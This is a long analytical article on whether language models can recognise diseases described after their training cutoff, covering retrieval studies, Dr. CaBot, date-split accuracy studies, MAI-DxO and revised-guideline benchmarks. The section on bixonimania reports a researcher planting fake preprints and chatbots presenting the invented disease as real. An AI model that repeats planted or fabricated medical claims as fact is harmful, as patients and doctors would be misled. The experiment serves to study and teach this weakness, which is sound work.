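The two views still disagree about whether a description without a name helps the patient. For COVID-19 it clearly could have, because "a contagious viral pneumonia that is not influenza" is reason enough to isolate a patient and look for the virus. Doctors in 1981 could likewise treat Pneumocystis pneumonia without knowing what had damaged their patients' immune systems. VEXAS is a harder case. In 2019, "severe inflammation with anaemia in an older man" would have accurately described many patients with the disease, but their doctors already knew that. To help such a patient, a model would have had to suggest something more, such as looking for a mutation in his bone marrow that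 might explain both problems.

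## The view that searching current literature removes the problem

Some people think that once a language model can search current literature, its training cutoff matters no more than the year a doctor graduated. Many chatbots can search the web, and hospitals can connect a model to a database of journal articles, so people who hold this view consider arguments about what a model can do from memory beside the point. A doctor who left medical school in 2010 heard no lectures on COVID-19 or VEXAS but can treat both after reading about them. If that doctor sees an older man with severe inflammation and anaemia, they don't have to guess that he might have a mutation in his bone marrow, because they can find the 2020 paper in which Beck and colleagues linked that mutation to VEXAS.

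Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, give the usual reasons for letting a model search, which are that medical knowledge keeps changing and doctors want sources they can check. However, they also cite reports that retrieval can make medical answers worse. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that search tools had mixed effects on accuracy for questions about revised guidelines, with changes ranging from −3.15% to +14.14%.

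The comparison with a doctor is also limited, because doctors look things up when they are unsure. A doctor who is confident that a patient has relapsing polychondritis has no reason to look for another disease, regardless of when they graduated.

### From the query to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, engineers collect documents, often the abstracts (short summaries) of journal articles. An embedding model turns each one into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the language model writes a search query, and the embedding model turns that into numbers as well. The search program then ranks the documents by their distance from the query, for example the ordinary straight-line distance:

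distance(q, a) = √[ (q₁ − a₁)² + (q₂ − a₂)² + … + (qₙ − aₙ)² ]

Here q₁, q₂, … are the numbers for the query, and a₁, a₂, … are the numbers for an abstract. The program adds the few closest documents to the prompt, alongside the patient's notes, and the model uses both to write its answer. In "agentic" systems, the model can also read the results, write a better query and search again.

Searching the literature does not change the model's weights. In terms of Bayes' rule, a successful search moves the new disease from the catch-all hypothesis to the list of known diagnoses, but only for that one answer.

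The search can fail at the first step, because the model has to consider a disease for which it has no name. If its diagnosis is already relapsing polychondritis, it will probably search for treatments for that disease. It could instead search by the patient's findings, which works better the more unusual they are. In July 1981, a search for Pneumocystis pneumonia in previously healthy young men would very probably have turned up the CDC's first report, since hardly anything else in the literature matched. In January 2020, a search for fever, dry cough and hazy patches in both lungs would have matched many older articles on other kinds of pneumonia.

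VEXAS lies somewhere between the two. Beck and colleagues described their patients partly by their existing diagnoses, so even a search for relapsing polychondritis could find their paper. But that search would also match decades of other articles on relapsing polychondritis, which could push the paper out of the top few results. Knowing the name would make the search much easier, but the embedding model has its own training cutoff and may poorly represent a name coined after that date.

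Kim and colleagues measured how often retrieval fails on ordinary medical questions. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts checked which of 1,924 essential facts, taken from expert answers, appeared in the retrieved passages and in the models' answers.

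Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained an essential fact, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. For the exam-style questions, which are closer to diagnosis because they describe a patient, only 15.5% of the passages were relevant, and 37% of the questions had no relevant passages. GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received and Llama 27.4%, and more than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. The share of GPT-4o's responses that were factual fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it.

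Irrelevant passages can also lead a model to omit facts it would otherwise have included. When the search failed to find an essential fact, Llama included that fact in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% when it answered without retrieval. If a patient had a new disease, articles about older illnesses might similarly make a model less likely to conclude that none of them fits, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

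Both models are old by December 2026, and newer ones probably write better queries. But the questions were about established medicine, which many documents cover, whereas a new disease may appear in only one. For retrieval to help, the database must contain that document, the query must resemble it, the search program must rank it high enough and the model must use it. As an illustration, if each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), though repeated searching would improve the odds.

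### Dr. CaBot

The New England Journal of Medicine has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. In each one, an expert reads the description of a difficult case and argues towards a diagnosis. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built Dr. CaBot, a system that does the expert's part.

CaBot is a language model with a set of search tools. For each patient, it retrieves two similar cases from more than 6,000 past conferences, and the model imitates the style of the experts' discussions. The model then searches a database of 1,623,047 abstracts and writes a differential diagnosis with citations. It can make up to 25 queries, each returning the five closest abstracts, so it retrieves at most 125 abstracts per patient, or about 1 in 13,000 of those in the database.

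To build the database, Buckley and colleagues copied OpenAlex, an open index of published research. They kept only clinical journals with an impact factor of at least 10, which means their articles are cited often. This left 204 journals, and fewer than half of the papers in them had an abstract to search. These choices are sensible for well-established medicine but suit new diseases less well, because journals that specialise in single case reports mostly fall below the threshold, and short letters, a common form for early reports, often have no abstract. The copy also lacks papers published since it was last updated.

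Buckley and colleagues tested the search separately, using 659 medical claims from conferences published since 2000. They removed the citation from each claim and asked models to suggest ten articles that might be the missing source. CaBot used OpenAI's o3 model with up to five searches of a database covering all the journals in the test. It included the correct article among its ten suggestions for 54% of the claims, compared with 27% for o3 alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the database, reached 44%.

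Search doubled o3's score, which is good evidence that search can find papers the model doesn't remember. Still, CaBot missed the right article for 46% of the claims, even though it had the text around each citation, a far more direct clue than a patient's symptoms. The scoring was strict, since a different article supporting the same claim earned no credit. Accuracy also fell for articles published before 1990 or after 2020, and the recent ones matter most for new diseases. The training cutoff can't fully explain the drop after 2020, because o3's training text runs to May 2024. Perhaps recent articles are harder to find because fewer later papers discuss them.

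The researchers also tested CaBot on patients whom doctors had failed to diagnose. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research study run by the US National Institutes of Health, accepts people who have had extensive tests without a diagnosis. Each patient's health care provider writes a letter summarising the case. Buckley and colleagues obtained 84 of these letters. Genetic counsellors excluded 12 because the letter contained too little information or there was no diagnosis to compare with CaBot's. For this test, CaBot ran on GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. It received only the letter, and a genetic counsellor compared its answer with the network's diagnosis.

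The network had examined 26 of the 72 patients and reached a diagnosis. For the other 46, it had only suggested a diagnosis from their records. There were also 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, but these were not for the same 26 patients, so the table divides the letters both ways. The row for letters that mentioned the diagnosis comes from subtraction.

| Letters | Number | Correct broad category | Specific disease or gene named |
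|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 50 (69%) | 46 (64%) |
| Network examined the patient and reached a diagnosis | 26 | 16 (62%) | 13 (50%) |
| Network suggested a diagnosis from records | 46 | 34 (74%) | 33 (72%) |
| Letter did not mention the diagnosis | 26 | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) |
| Letter mentioned the diagnosis | 46 | 40 (87%) | 38 (83%) |

CaBot named the disease or gene for 64% of the patients, but the last two rows are more relevant here. When the letter already mentioned the diagnosis, perhaps as one suspicion among several, CaBot usually included it in its list. When the letter didn't, CaBot named the disease or gene in 8 of 26 cases and ranked it first in 6. That is impressive for patients who had stumped their doctors, and a list that contains the right answer about a third of the time could save some of them years of waiting for a diagnosis.

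Buckley and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about new diseases, because an undiagnosed patient can have a disease that has been in the literature for decades, and they do not separate diseases described before GPT-5.4's cutoff from any described after it. Their check on newer conference cases found similar performance, but it also tests unseen cases, which need not involve new diseases. They do not report how GPT-5.4 did on the letters without search, so the eight successes could have come from its memory, from the abstracts or from both.

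### Before the first report

Search can only find what someone has already written down. The Los Angeles doctors who reported the first AIDS cases had no earlier report to find, and neither did the doctors who treated the first VEXAS patients.

The length of this period depends on where the model searches. A live web search could have found the Wuhan health authorities' first statement almost at once. A search limited to journal articles would have found almost nothing until the second half of January 2020. A model that searches a copied database, like CaBot's, can't find even a published article until someone makes a new copy.

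In a fast-growing epidemic, most patients are diagnosed after the first report is published. AIDS cases at first doubled roughly every half-year. At that rate, about three quarters of all patients diagnosed by a given date were diagnosed in the preceding year. So by June 1982, a year after the first report, most patients had been diagnosed when a search could have found it. This is a strong argument for giving models search.

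Someone still has to write the first report of a new disease without being able to look it up. If doctors come to rely on models that return the closest known diagnosis, with citations, that report could take longer to appear.

### Bixonimania, a disease that does not exist

A model that searches for unfamiliar diseases can also find a fake one. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

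In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about bixonimania, followed by two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes a pink discolouration of the eyelids linked to blue light and affecting about 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in which four weeks of blue light deepened the colour by 15%. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, and his university do not exist.

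Osmanovic Thunström left plenty of clues that the preprints were fake. The results section of the first contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and its acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy. The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Both preprints also wrongly give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red, and the second mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

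Several chatbots nevertheless presented the condition as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* adds that Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, repeated the figure of one in 90,000. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, while others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light, which is closer to diagnosis.

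When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled out other explanations and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. Suggesting the common conditions first would be sensible for a real disease that affected one person in 90,000.

The timing suggests that the chatbots relied partly on live search. ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026) dates their answers to mid-April 2024. The preprint server's record for *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* shows that it received the paper on 15 April but did not put it online until 26 April. If both dates are right, the first answers relied on the blog posts. Developers usually need months to turn new text into a released model, so the chatbots probably found the posts by searching.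 Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training data more, which could have contributed to later answers.

The invented disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a reference for it. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more credible to language models. The journal's editor retracted the article on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and notes that the authors disagreed. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania*, which had been online for 23 months.

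In March 2026, according to ThePrint, some chatbots were calling bixonimania "not widely recognized" while others still described it as a proposed type of dark circles. NDTV reports that chatbots changed their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public, and that Google attributed Gemini's earlier answer to a previous model. However, a chatbot can now find many articles explaining that the disease is fake, so a correct answer today doesn't mean it would recognise another fake disease. The published accounts also give only examples of wrong answers, so they don't show how common the error is.

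### Source ranking and human review

People who favour search respond to both kinds of error by saying that the system can rank good sources first and a doctor can check what it finds.

CaBot's limit of 204 journals is one way to rank sources. It would have excluded both bixonimania preprints and the Cureus article but included the VEXAS discovery paper, which appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine. But a real disease can look much like bixonimania in its first weeks, when there may be only a few documents about it, perhaps preprints or local bulletins, and no textbook mentions it. A filter strict enough to remove every invented disease would also remove some early reports of real ones.

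Kim and colleagues trained a different filter on their experts' judgments to discard irrelevant passages, and combined it with a method that uses the model's own reasoning to write better queries. On 2,374 medical exam questions, the improved system had higher average accuracy than ordinary retrieval for all nine language models tested. It also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on published case puzzles by 5.0 percentage points. On real dermatology records, the share of cases in which Llama ranked the right diagnosis first rose by 10.5 points. On the exam questions, however, the gains over no retrieval were smaller for better models, and the two best models gained nothing.

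Those two models had probably learned most of the answers in training, which would be impossible with a new disease, so the lack of a gain is not good evidence against search here. The other results support better retrieval in general, but the filter selects text for relevance without checking whether it is true. A preprint on pink eyelids and blue light is highly relevant to a patient with pink eyelids who spends all day at a screen. A professional appearance may make the problem worse. ThePrint mentions a January 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, which found that models were more likely to produce false information when the material they read was in a professional medical format than when it came from informal sources such as social media.

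The evidence on human review is mixed as well. Five doctors compared CaBot's written discussions with those of the journal's experts, without knowing which was which. They rated CaBot higher on every measure, including citation quality, and failed to identify the source in 46 of 62 comparisons. These results are encouraging if CaBot's answers are right, but they also suggest that doctors may not notice when an answer is wrong.

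Reviewers have missed many other fabrications in published papers besides the invented disease. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit of open-access papers that flagged thousands of references to articles that appear not to exist. In one paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Osmanovic Thunström still wants more human review, and she blames both the chatbots and the people who stopped reading their sources.

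None of these studies measured both errors together by mixing real new diseases with invented ones in the search results. But a doctor with one patient has an advantage over a search filter, because the doctor can test the model's suggestion. The doctor can check for VEXAS with a genetic test for the UBA1 mutation, and can find out that bixonimania is invented by reading the first preprint as far as the results.

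## Whether accuracy falls on cases published after the cutoff

A model that answers from memory should do worse on patients described after its training text ends. Researchers check this with a date split, comparing the model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff. Journals date everything they publish, so the check is easy to do, and several studies of AI diagnosis include a date split. Most of them report little or no fall in accuracy.

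### What a date split can show

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 75% of the cases published before its cutoff and 60% of those published after it. The model may have read the earlier cases and their diagnoses during training, which would inflate the 75% and make the 60% closer to what a doctor could expect with a real patient. Or the model may lack medical knowledge that the later cases require. The later cases may also be harder, in which case the fall has nothing to do with the cutoff.

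How much models memorise depends on the text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given the first 50 tokens of a document would continue with at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. For full-text medical articles, the rate was 0.18% for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and 0.25% for Meditron-7B, a version trained further on medical text. But a model can remember a case's diagnosis without being able to recite the article, so low rates of copying don't rule out scores inflated by memorisation.

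A score that stays level is also hard to interpret. The case records of the New England Journal of Medicine, which most of these studies use, are available only to subscribers, so a model may not have read the earlier ones either. More importantly, most of the later cases are unseen cases of known diseases. Let f be the share of later cases in which the answer is a new disease. Then:

accuracy after the cutoff = (1 − f) × accuracy on known diseases + f × accuracy on new diseases

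A test might contain 30 cases published after the cutoff, only one of them a new disease. A model that correctly diagnoses 75% of cases of known diseases would score 72.5% on average if it never recognised new diseases and 75.8% if it always did. That is a difference of one case, so it would be hard to tell from the overall score whether a model can recognise new diseases.

### The 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine

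The most detailed date split comes from a study mainly about how far a doctor's opinion sways a model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, started with 78 case records that the journal published between January 2024 and January 2026. They dropped 17, mostly because nobody could have reached the diagnosis from the opening description alone. They gave the other 61 to eight models, some at several settings for how much the model reasons before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version was given each case 20 times and listed three to seven possible diagnoses each time. An answer counted as correct if the list included the right diagnosis.

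Lopez and colleagues could compare earlier and later cases for 17 of the 21 versions. Of the other four, the two versions of Qwen3, an open model, had no published cutoff. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all 61 cases came after the cutoff, and the models scored 56.6% and 44.5% respectively. The table gives the results when the models saw only the case description. The figures after the Claude models' names are limits on how many tokens they could use for reasoning.

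| Model and reasoning setting | Training cutoff | Cases before / after | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | September 2024 | 18 / 43 | 75.6 | 75.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal | October 2024 | 22 / 39 | 72.3 | 76.7 | +4.4 |
| GPT-5, low | October 2024 | 22 / 39 | 80.7 | 82.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5, medium | October 2024 | 22 / 39 | 80.7 | 83.6 | +2.9 |
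| GPT-5, high | October 2024 | 22 / 39 | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 74.4 | 79.0 | +4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 76.0 | 80.2 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 75.5 | 82.7 | +7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 76.3 | 81.7 | +5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, none | May 2025 | 41 / 20 | 73.2 | 76.5 | +3.3 |
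| Claude Opus 4.5, 1,024 | May 2025 | 41 / 20 | 73.0 | 73.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 16,000 | May 2025 | 41 / 20 | 75.4 | 75.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 32,000 | May 2025 | 41 / 20 | 73.7 | 75.8 | +2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 74.8 | 66.0 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,024 | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 72.6 | 69.3 | −3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16,000 | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 73.9 | 68.2 | −5.7 |
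| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32,000 | January 2025 | 31 / 30 | 75.2 | 67.5 | −7.7 |

Twelve of the 17 versions did slightly better on the later cases, and the average score rose by 0.8 points. If these models had got the earlier cases right mainly from memory, most of them should have done worse on the later ones. All of these models are about a year old or more by December 2026, and newer models will have later cutoffs.

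Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. According to the text, no model did significantly better on the earlier cases after correction for multiple comparisons. But the table lists two of Sonnet's four drops in accuracy as significant, with corrected p-values of 0.008 and 0.016.

The text is probably nearer the truth. Lopez and colleagues describe a test on each case's average score, but p-values this small are about what one would get by treating all 1,220 runs as separate patients. Twenty runs on one patient contain much less information than one run on each of twenty patients, because a model that misses a diagnosis once will probably miss it again. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of cases. For 30 cases with 20 runs each, it is:

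effective number = (30 × 20) ÷ (1 + 19ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs on the same case. If all the cases were equally hard, ρ would be 0 and the runs would give as much information as 600 independent cases. If the model solved each case either every time or never, ρ would be 1 and the runs would give only as much as 30. At a ρ of 0.5, they would give as much as 57. The 95% margin of error on Sonnet's fall of 8.8 points is about 5 points if ρ is 0 and about 23 if ρ is 1. Cases in a journal of diagnostic puzzles are certainly not equally hard, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

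If Sonnet 4.5's drop in accuracy on the later cases is real, it probably didn't happen just because those cases were harder. Gemini 3 has the same stated cutoff, so both models have the same 31 earlier and 30 later cases. They were about equally accurate on the earlier cases, but on the later ones Gemini improved while Sonnet got worse. The remaining explanations are that Sonnet had memorised some of the earlier cases, lacked knowledge needed for the later ones, or has some other weakness that the later ones happened to expose. Comparing models on the same cases is more informative than looking at one model alone, because differences between the cases partly cancel out.

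Lopez and colleagues also gave the models a doctor's list of possible diagnoses with the right one removed, along with some poor suggestions for what to do next, and told them to analyse the case independently. This test more closely resembles the situation with a new disease, which a doctor would unknowingly leave off the list. The misleading list lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. With this list, the difference between earlier and later cases stayed small for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5, from −4.6 to +6.6 points. Sonnet's accuracy was 13.6 to 17.3 points lower on the later cases. Perhaps a model is less likely to abandon a diagnosis when it has read about the case, though the small number of cases is again a problem.

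### CPC-Bench and the 63 case reports

Buckley and colleagues, who built Dr. CaBot, made a similar check with CPC-Bench, a set of test questions they wrote from the journal's case conferences. Its main diagnosis task has 377 cases published between January 2015 and 27 February 2025. The models tested include o3, whose training text ends in May 2024. They report "similar performance" on newer cases and take this as a reason to worry less about answers leaking into the training text. If the cases are spread evenly over those ten years, only about 28 of the 377 appeared after o3's cutoff.

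Splitting cases by publication date requires an extra precaution when a model can search, because the database may contain the case itself. Buckley and colleagues removed each case's own abstract from CaBot's search results. Otherwise, CaBot could have looked up the answers even to cases published after the cutoff.

Shieh, Tran and colleagues (2024) made the oldest and smallest comparison of cases by publication date in *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*. They looked for a published case report on the disease in each of 109 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and found 63. They gave ChatGPT 4.0 the patient's history from each report, without the tests that would settle the diagnosis, and asked for the three most likely diseases. ChatGPT included the correct disease for 47 of the 63 patients (74.6%) and listed it first for 33.

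The researchers used 2021 as the dividing line, since ChatGPT's training text could have included earlier reports. There were 54 reports from before 2021 and nine from after it, and they found no statistical difference in accuracy. With only nine later reports, though, they could hardly have found one. At ChatGPT's overall rate it would get about seven of the nine right. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p̂ out of n cases, known as the Wilson interval, is:

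[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval for seven out of nine runs from 45% to 94%, so the score is compatible with a model that is wrong more often than right and with one that almost never errs. Given 47 correct answers in all, the usual tests would have detected a fall only if ChatGPT had got four or fewer of the nine later reports right, compared with about 80% of the earlier ones.

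Many of ChatGPT's mistakes involved very rare diseases, or diseases that looked like something else. One infant had VACTERL association, a group of birth defects that can affect the spine, heart, windpipe, kidneys and limbs. The infant's main symptoms were breathing problems, and ChatGPT suggested pneumonia, bronchiectasis (damaged, widened airways) and tuberculosis. These diagnoses addressed the symptoms but not their underlying cause. A model could easily make the same mistake with a new disease, but VACTERL association was already well known, so the cutoff can't explain this error. As of December 2026, the version of ChatGPT tested is also more than three years old.

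### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The best-known recent result on the journal's cases comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The study was published in Science in October 2026. On 304 of the cases, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis about 83% of the time, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the five roles: one doctor proposes diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the reasoning.

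The news coverage didn't break that score down by date. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the same single figure, 83%, for the difficult cases. It adds that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from better underlying models. The report doesn't give the number of cases published after those models' cutoffs or a separate score for them, so the 83% can't be used to judge whether accuracy falls.

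The age of the cases is also a problem. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), also used 304 of the journal's cases and reported 80% accuracy with o3. If the 304 cases are the same, all of them had appeared by 2025. Some could still be unseen by GPT-5, whose cutoff was in autumn 2024 according to Lopez and colleagues. But each new model has a later cutoff, so researchers have to keep adding recent cases to a date split, or it will eventually have none from after the cutoff.

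A case can be hard for reasons that have little to do with new knowledge, as one in 字母榜's report shows. A patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disorders. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy. The MAI-DxO role that argues against the leading diagnosis might also help with a new disease, since it looks for findings that the leading diagnosis doesn't explain, and this would be worth testing.

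### How many cases a date split needs

The number of cases required follows from the size of the fall one wants to detect. Let p₁ be the accuracy before the cutoff and p₂ the accuracy after it. By the usual convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The number needed in each group is then about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

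To detect a fall from 75% to 60%, a study would need about 150 cases in each group (7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225). To detect a fall from 75% to 70%, it would need about 1,250. None of the 17 model versions that Lopez and colleagues could compare had more than 43 cases after its cutoff, and Shieh and colleagues had only nine such cases. Running each case 20 times helps to measure a model's accuracy on that case, but it doesn't make up for having too few cases.

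The New England Journal doesn't publish that many. Buckley and colleagues counted 409 case conferences in a little over ten years, or about 40 a year, so a researcher who wanted 150 from after a model's cutoff would have to wait almost four years. By then, hardly anyone would still be using the model. Other journals publish far more case reports, so a large enough date split is possible, but somebody would have to collect the reports and check that the descriptions don't reveal the answers.

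A drop in accuracy caused by new diseases would be even harder to detect. Suppose 5% of the later cases were new diseases, which is surely too high for an ordinary journal, and the model missed every one. Its accuracy would fall from 75% to 71.25%, and detecting that drop would take about 2,200 cases in each group. A researcher interested in new diseases would do better to examine those cases directly.

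### How many of the later cases were new diseases

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the cases involve diseases first described after the cutoff. Lopez and colleagues sort their 61 cases by specialty, and infectious diseases are the largest group with 15, followed by neurology with six, but they don't say when each disease was first described. Buckley and colleagues and Shieh and colleagues don't report a count either.

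The test cases probably include few newly described diseases because of how the researchers chose them. Shieh and colleagues started from exam questions, and exams don't usually cover diseases that doctors have only just described. Lopez and colleagues dropped cases that needed later test results to solve, and doctors can often identify a new disease only with a special test. For example, they would probably have dropped a 2020 case of VEXAS, because doctors need a genetic test to confirm it.

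Lopez and colleagues list the identifier of every case they used, so a researcher with a subscription could easily look up each final diagnosis, find when the disease was first described, and compare that date with each model's cutoff. Sorting cases by when the disease was discovered, instead of when the case was published, would better test whether models can recognise diseases first described after their training. Geneticists date their discoveries precisely enough that researchers have tried this with genes.

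Until someone does the count, the results on case reports show only that recent models diagnose unseen cases about as well as cases that could have been in their training data. People on both sides of the argument expect this.

### Questions from revised guidelines

A test based on medical guidelines avoids part of this problem because the correct answer has changed. Guan and colleagues used the guideline questions in TempoMed-Bench to test search tools, but they built the set mainly to find out what models retain from training.

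They began with PubMed Central, a free archive of more than 7.5 million medical papers, and selected 23,195 that had "guideline" in the title or were labelled as guidelines. A language model then picked out the official guidelines of professional societies and searched for earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic. This produced 3,411 series, most with only one earlier version. Where the full text of both versions was available, a model searched for a recommendation that had clearly changed, and a second model checked the result against strict criteria, which left 721 changes.

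Guan and colleagues turned each change into a multiple-choice question in the style of the US licensing exam. Each question has five options: one that matches the current guideline, one that matches the old guideline, two that are plausible but match neither, and "I don't know". The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026 and the old ones from 2001 to 2025. They asked each question three times with the options in different orders, since models sometimes choose an option because of its position.

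GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1%, one of the wrong options 2.9%, and "I don't know" 2.5%. The other 8.9% of its answers were invalid. Its mistakes were usually advice that had once been right. This is the error to expect from a model that had missed a revision, and it could be hard to spot in a hospital.

GPT-4.1 did about as well, with 71.1%. GPT-4o scored 45.0%, mostly because it answered "I don't know" 36.7% of the time. When it chose a recommendation, it was correct about 83% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 at 80%. Models can evidently abstain often when given the option, though the newer ones did so less. All these models are at least a year old as of December 2026.

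### The decline by guideline year

Guan and colleagues then grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline. Every model's accuracy declined gradually as the guidance became more recent. The team fitted a straight line to this decline, marked each model's cutoff on the graph, and found no sharp drop there. If a cutoff separated full knowledge from none, accuracy should have held steady up to that point and then plunged.

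Their explanation is that newer guidance appears less often in training text, while other papers have had years to cite and repeat the older guidance. This fits what is known about the months before a cutoff, when little has yet been written about recent events. However, they offer it only as one plausible explanation, and neither they nor, it seems, anyone else has tested it.

Li and colleagues' experiments give some indirect support to the idea that accuracy falls on cases published after the cutoff. On their measure of copying from a collection of clinical guidelines, Llama 2 7B scored 1.23%, while Meditron-7B, which had further training on medical text including guidelines, scored 10.48%. The larger Meditron-70B scored 21.78%. More exposure to guidelines clearly improves a model's recall of their wording, so less exposure to recent ones could plausibly make recall worse. But Li and colleagues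 did not compare old guidelines with new ones.

If accuracy falls only because newer guidelines are scarcer in the training text, it should decline until the cutoff and then level off, since guidelines published one and two years after the cutoff are equally absent from that text. Guan and colleagues instead describe an approximately straight decline. But the 721 questions are spread over 19 years, at most a few of which fall after any recent model's cutoff, so it would be hard to tell a decline that levels off from one that continues. Testing this prediction well would require more questions from recent guidelines.

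The lack of a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff could also be because guidelines usually follow the evidence. For example, trials of a new obesity drug appear in journals, and regulators approve the drug, before a medical society recommends it. A model trained on text that includes the trials might choose the new recommendation even if the guideline itself was not in that text. Some of its correct answers after the cutoff would then be inferences, as people who think reasoning carries over would hope. For a new infection, a model would have much less earlier evidence to draw on.

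The recent questions may also be harder. A society's first guideline may settle the large issues and its later revisions the details. If so, the later changes would be harder for anyone to remember. The same doubt applies to splitting cases by date, and grouping the questions by year does not remove it.

Researchers could test this directly by counting how often recommendations appear in a model's training text, much as Jia and colleagues counted how often diagnoses and findings appeared together in the training text of an open model. OLMo 3 7B, which scored 57.5% when Guan and colleagues tested it, would suit this because its developers publish its training text. If scarcity is the cause, OLMo should do better on guidelines that its training text mentions more often than on others from the same year, and the year itself should make little difference once researchers account for the number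 of mentions.

### Superseded guidance and search

Guan and colleagues also changed the year in each question to that of the old guideline, so that the old recommendation became the correct answer. Accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidance. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, compared with 79.7% on current guidance. The 79.7% is higher than the 70.7% above because it leaves out invalid answers and "I don't know".

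Scarce text could still explain this, even though old guidance has had the longest time to accumulate mentions. The question is harder because the model has to match each recommendation to its year, and many articles that repeat a recommendation won't include the date it came into force.

Another experiment suggests that models are bad at placing their own knowledge in time. For guidelines with one old and one new version, the researchers asked models whether each recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so for 3.6% of the guidelines and GPT-4.1's for 1.8%. For 78% of the guidelines, GPT-5's answers followed no sensible pattern. A model with this weakness is poorly placed to warn a doctor that the criteria it is applying may have changed since its training.

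The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The overall effect ranged from −3 to +14 points, but search helped less with current guidance.

| Model and tools | Current guidance (%) | Change (points) | Superseded guidance (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | – | 27.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | −1.2 | 30.9 | +3.6 |
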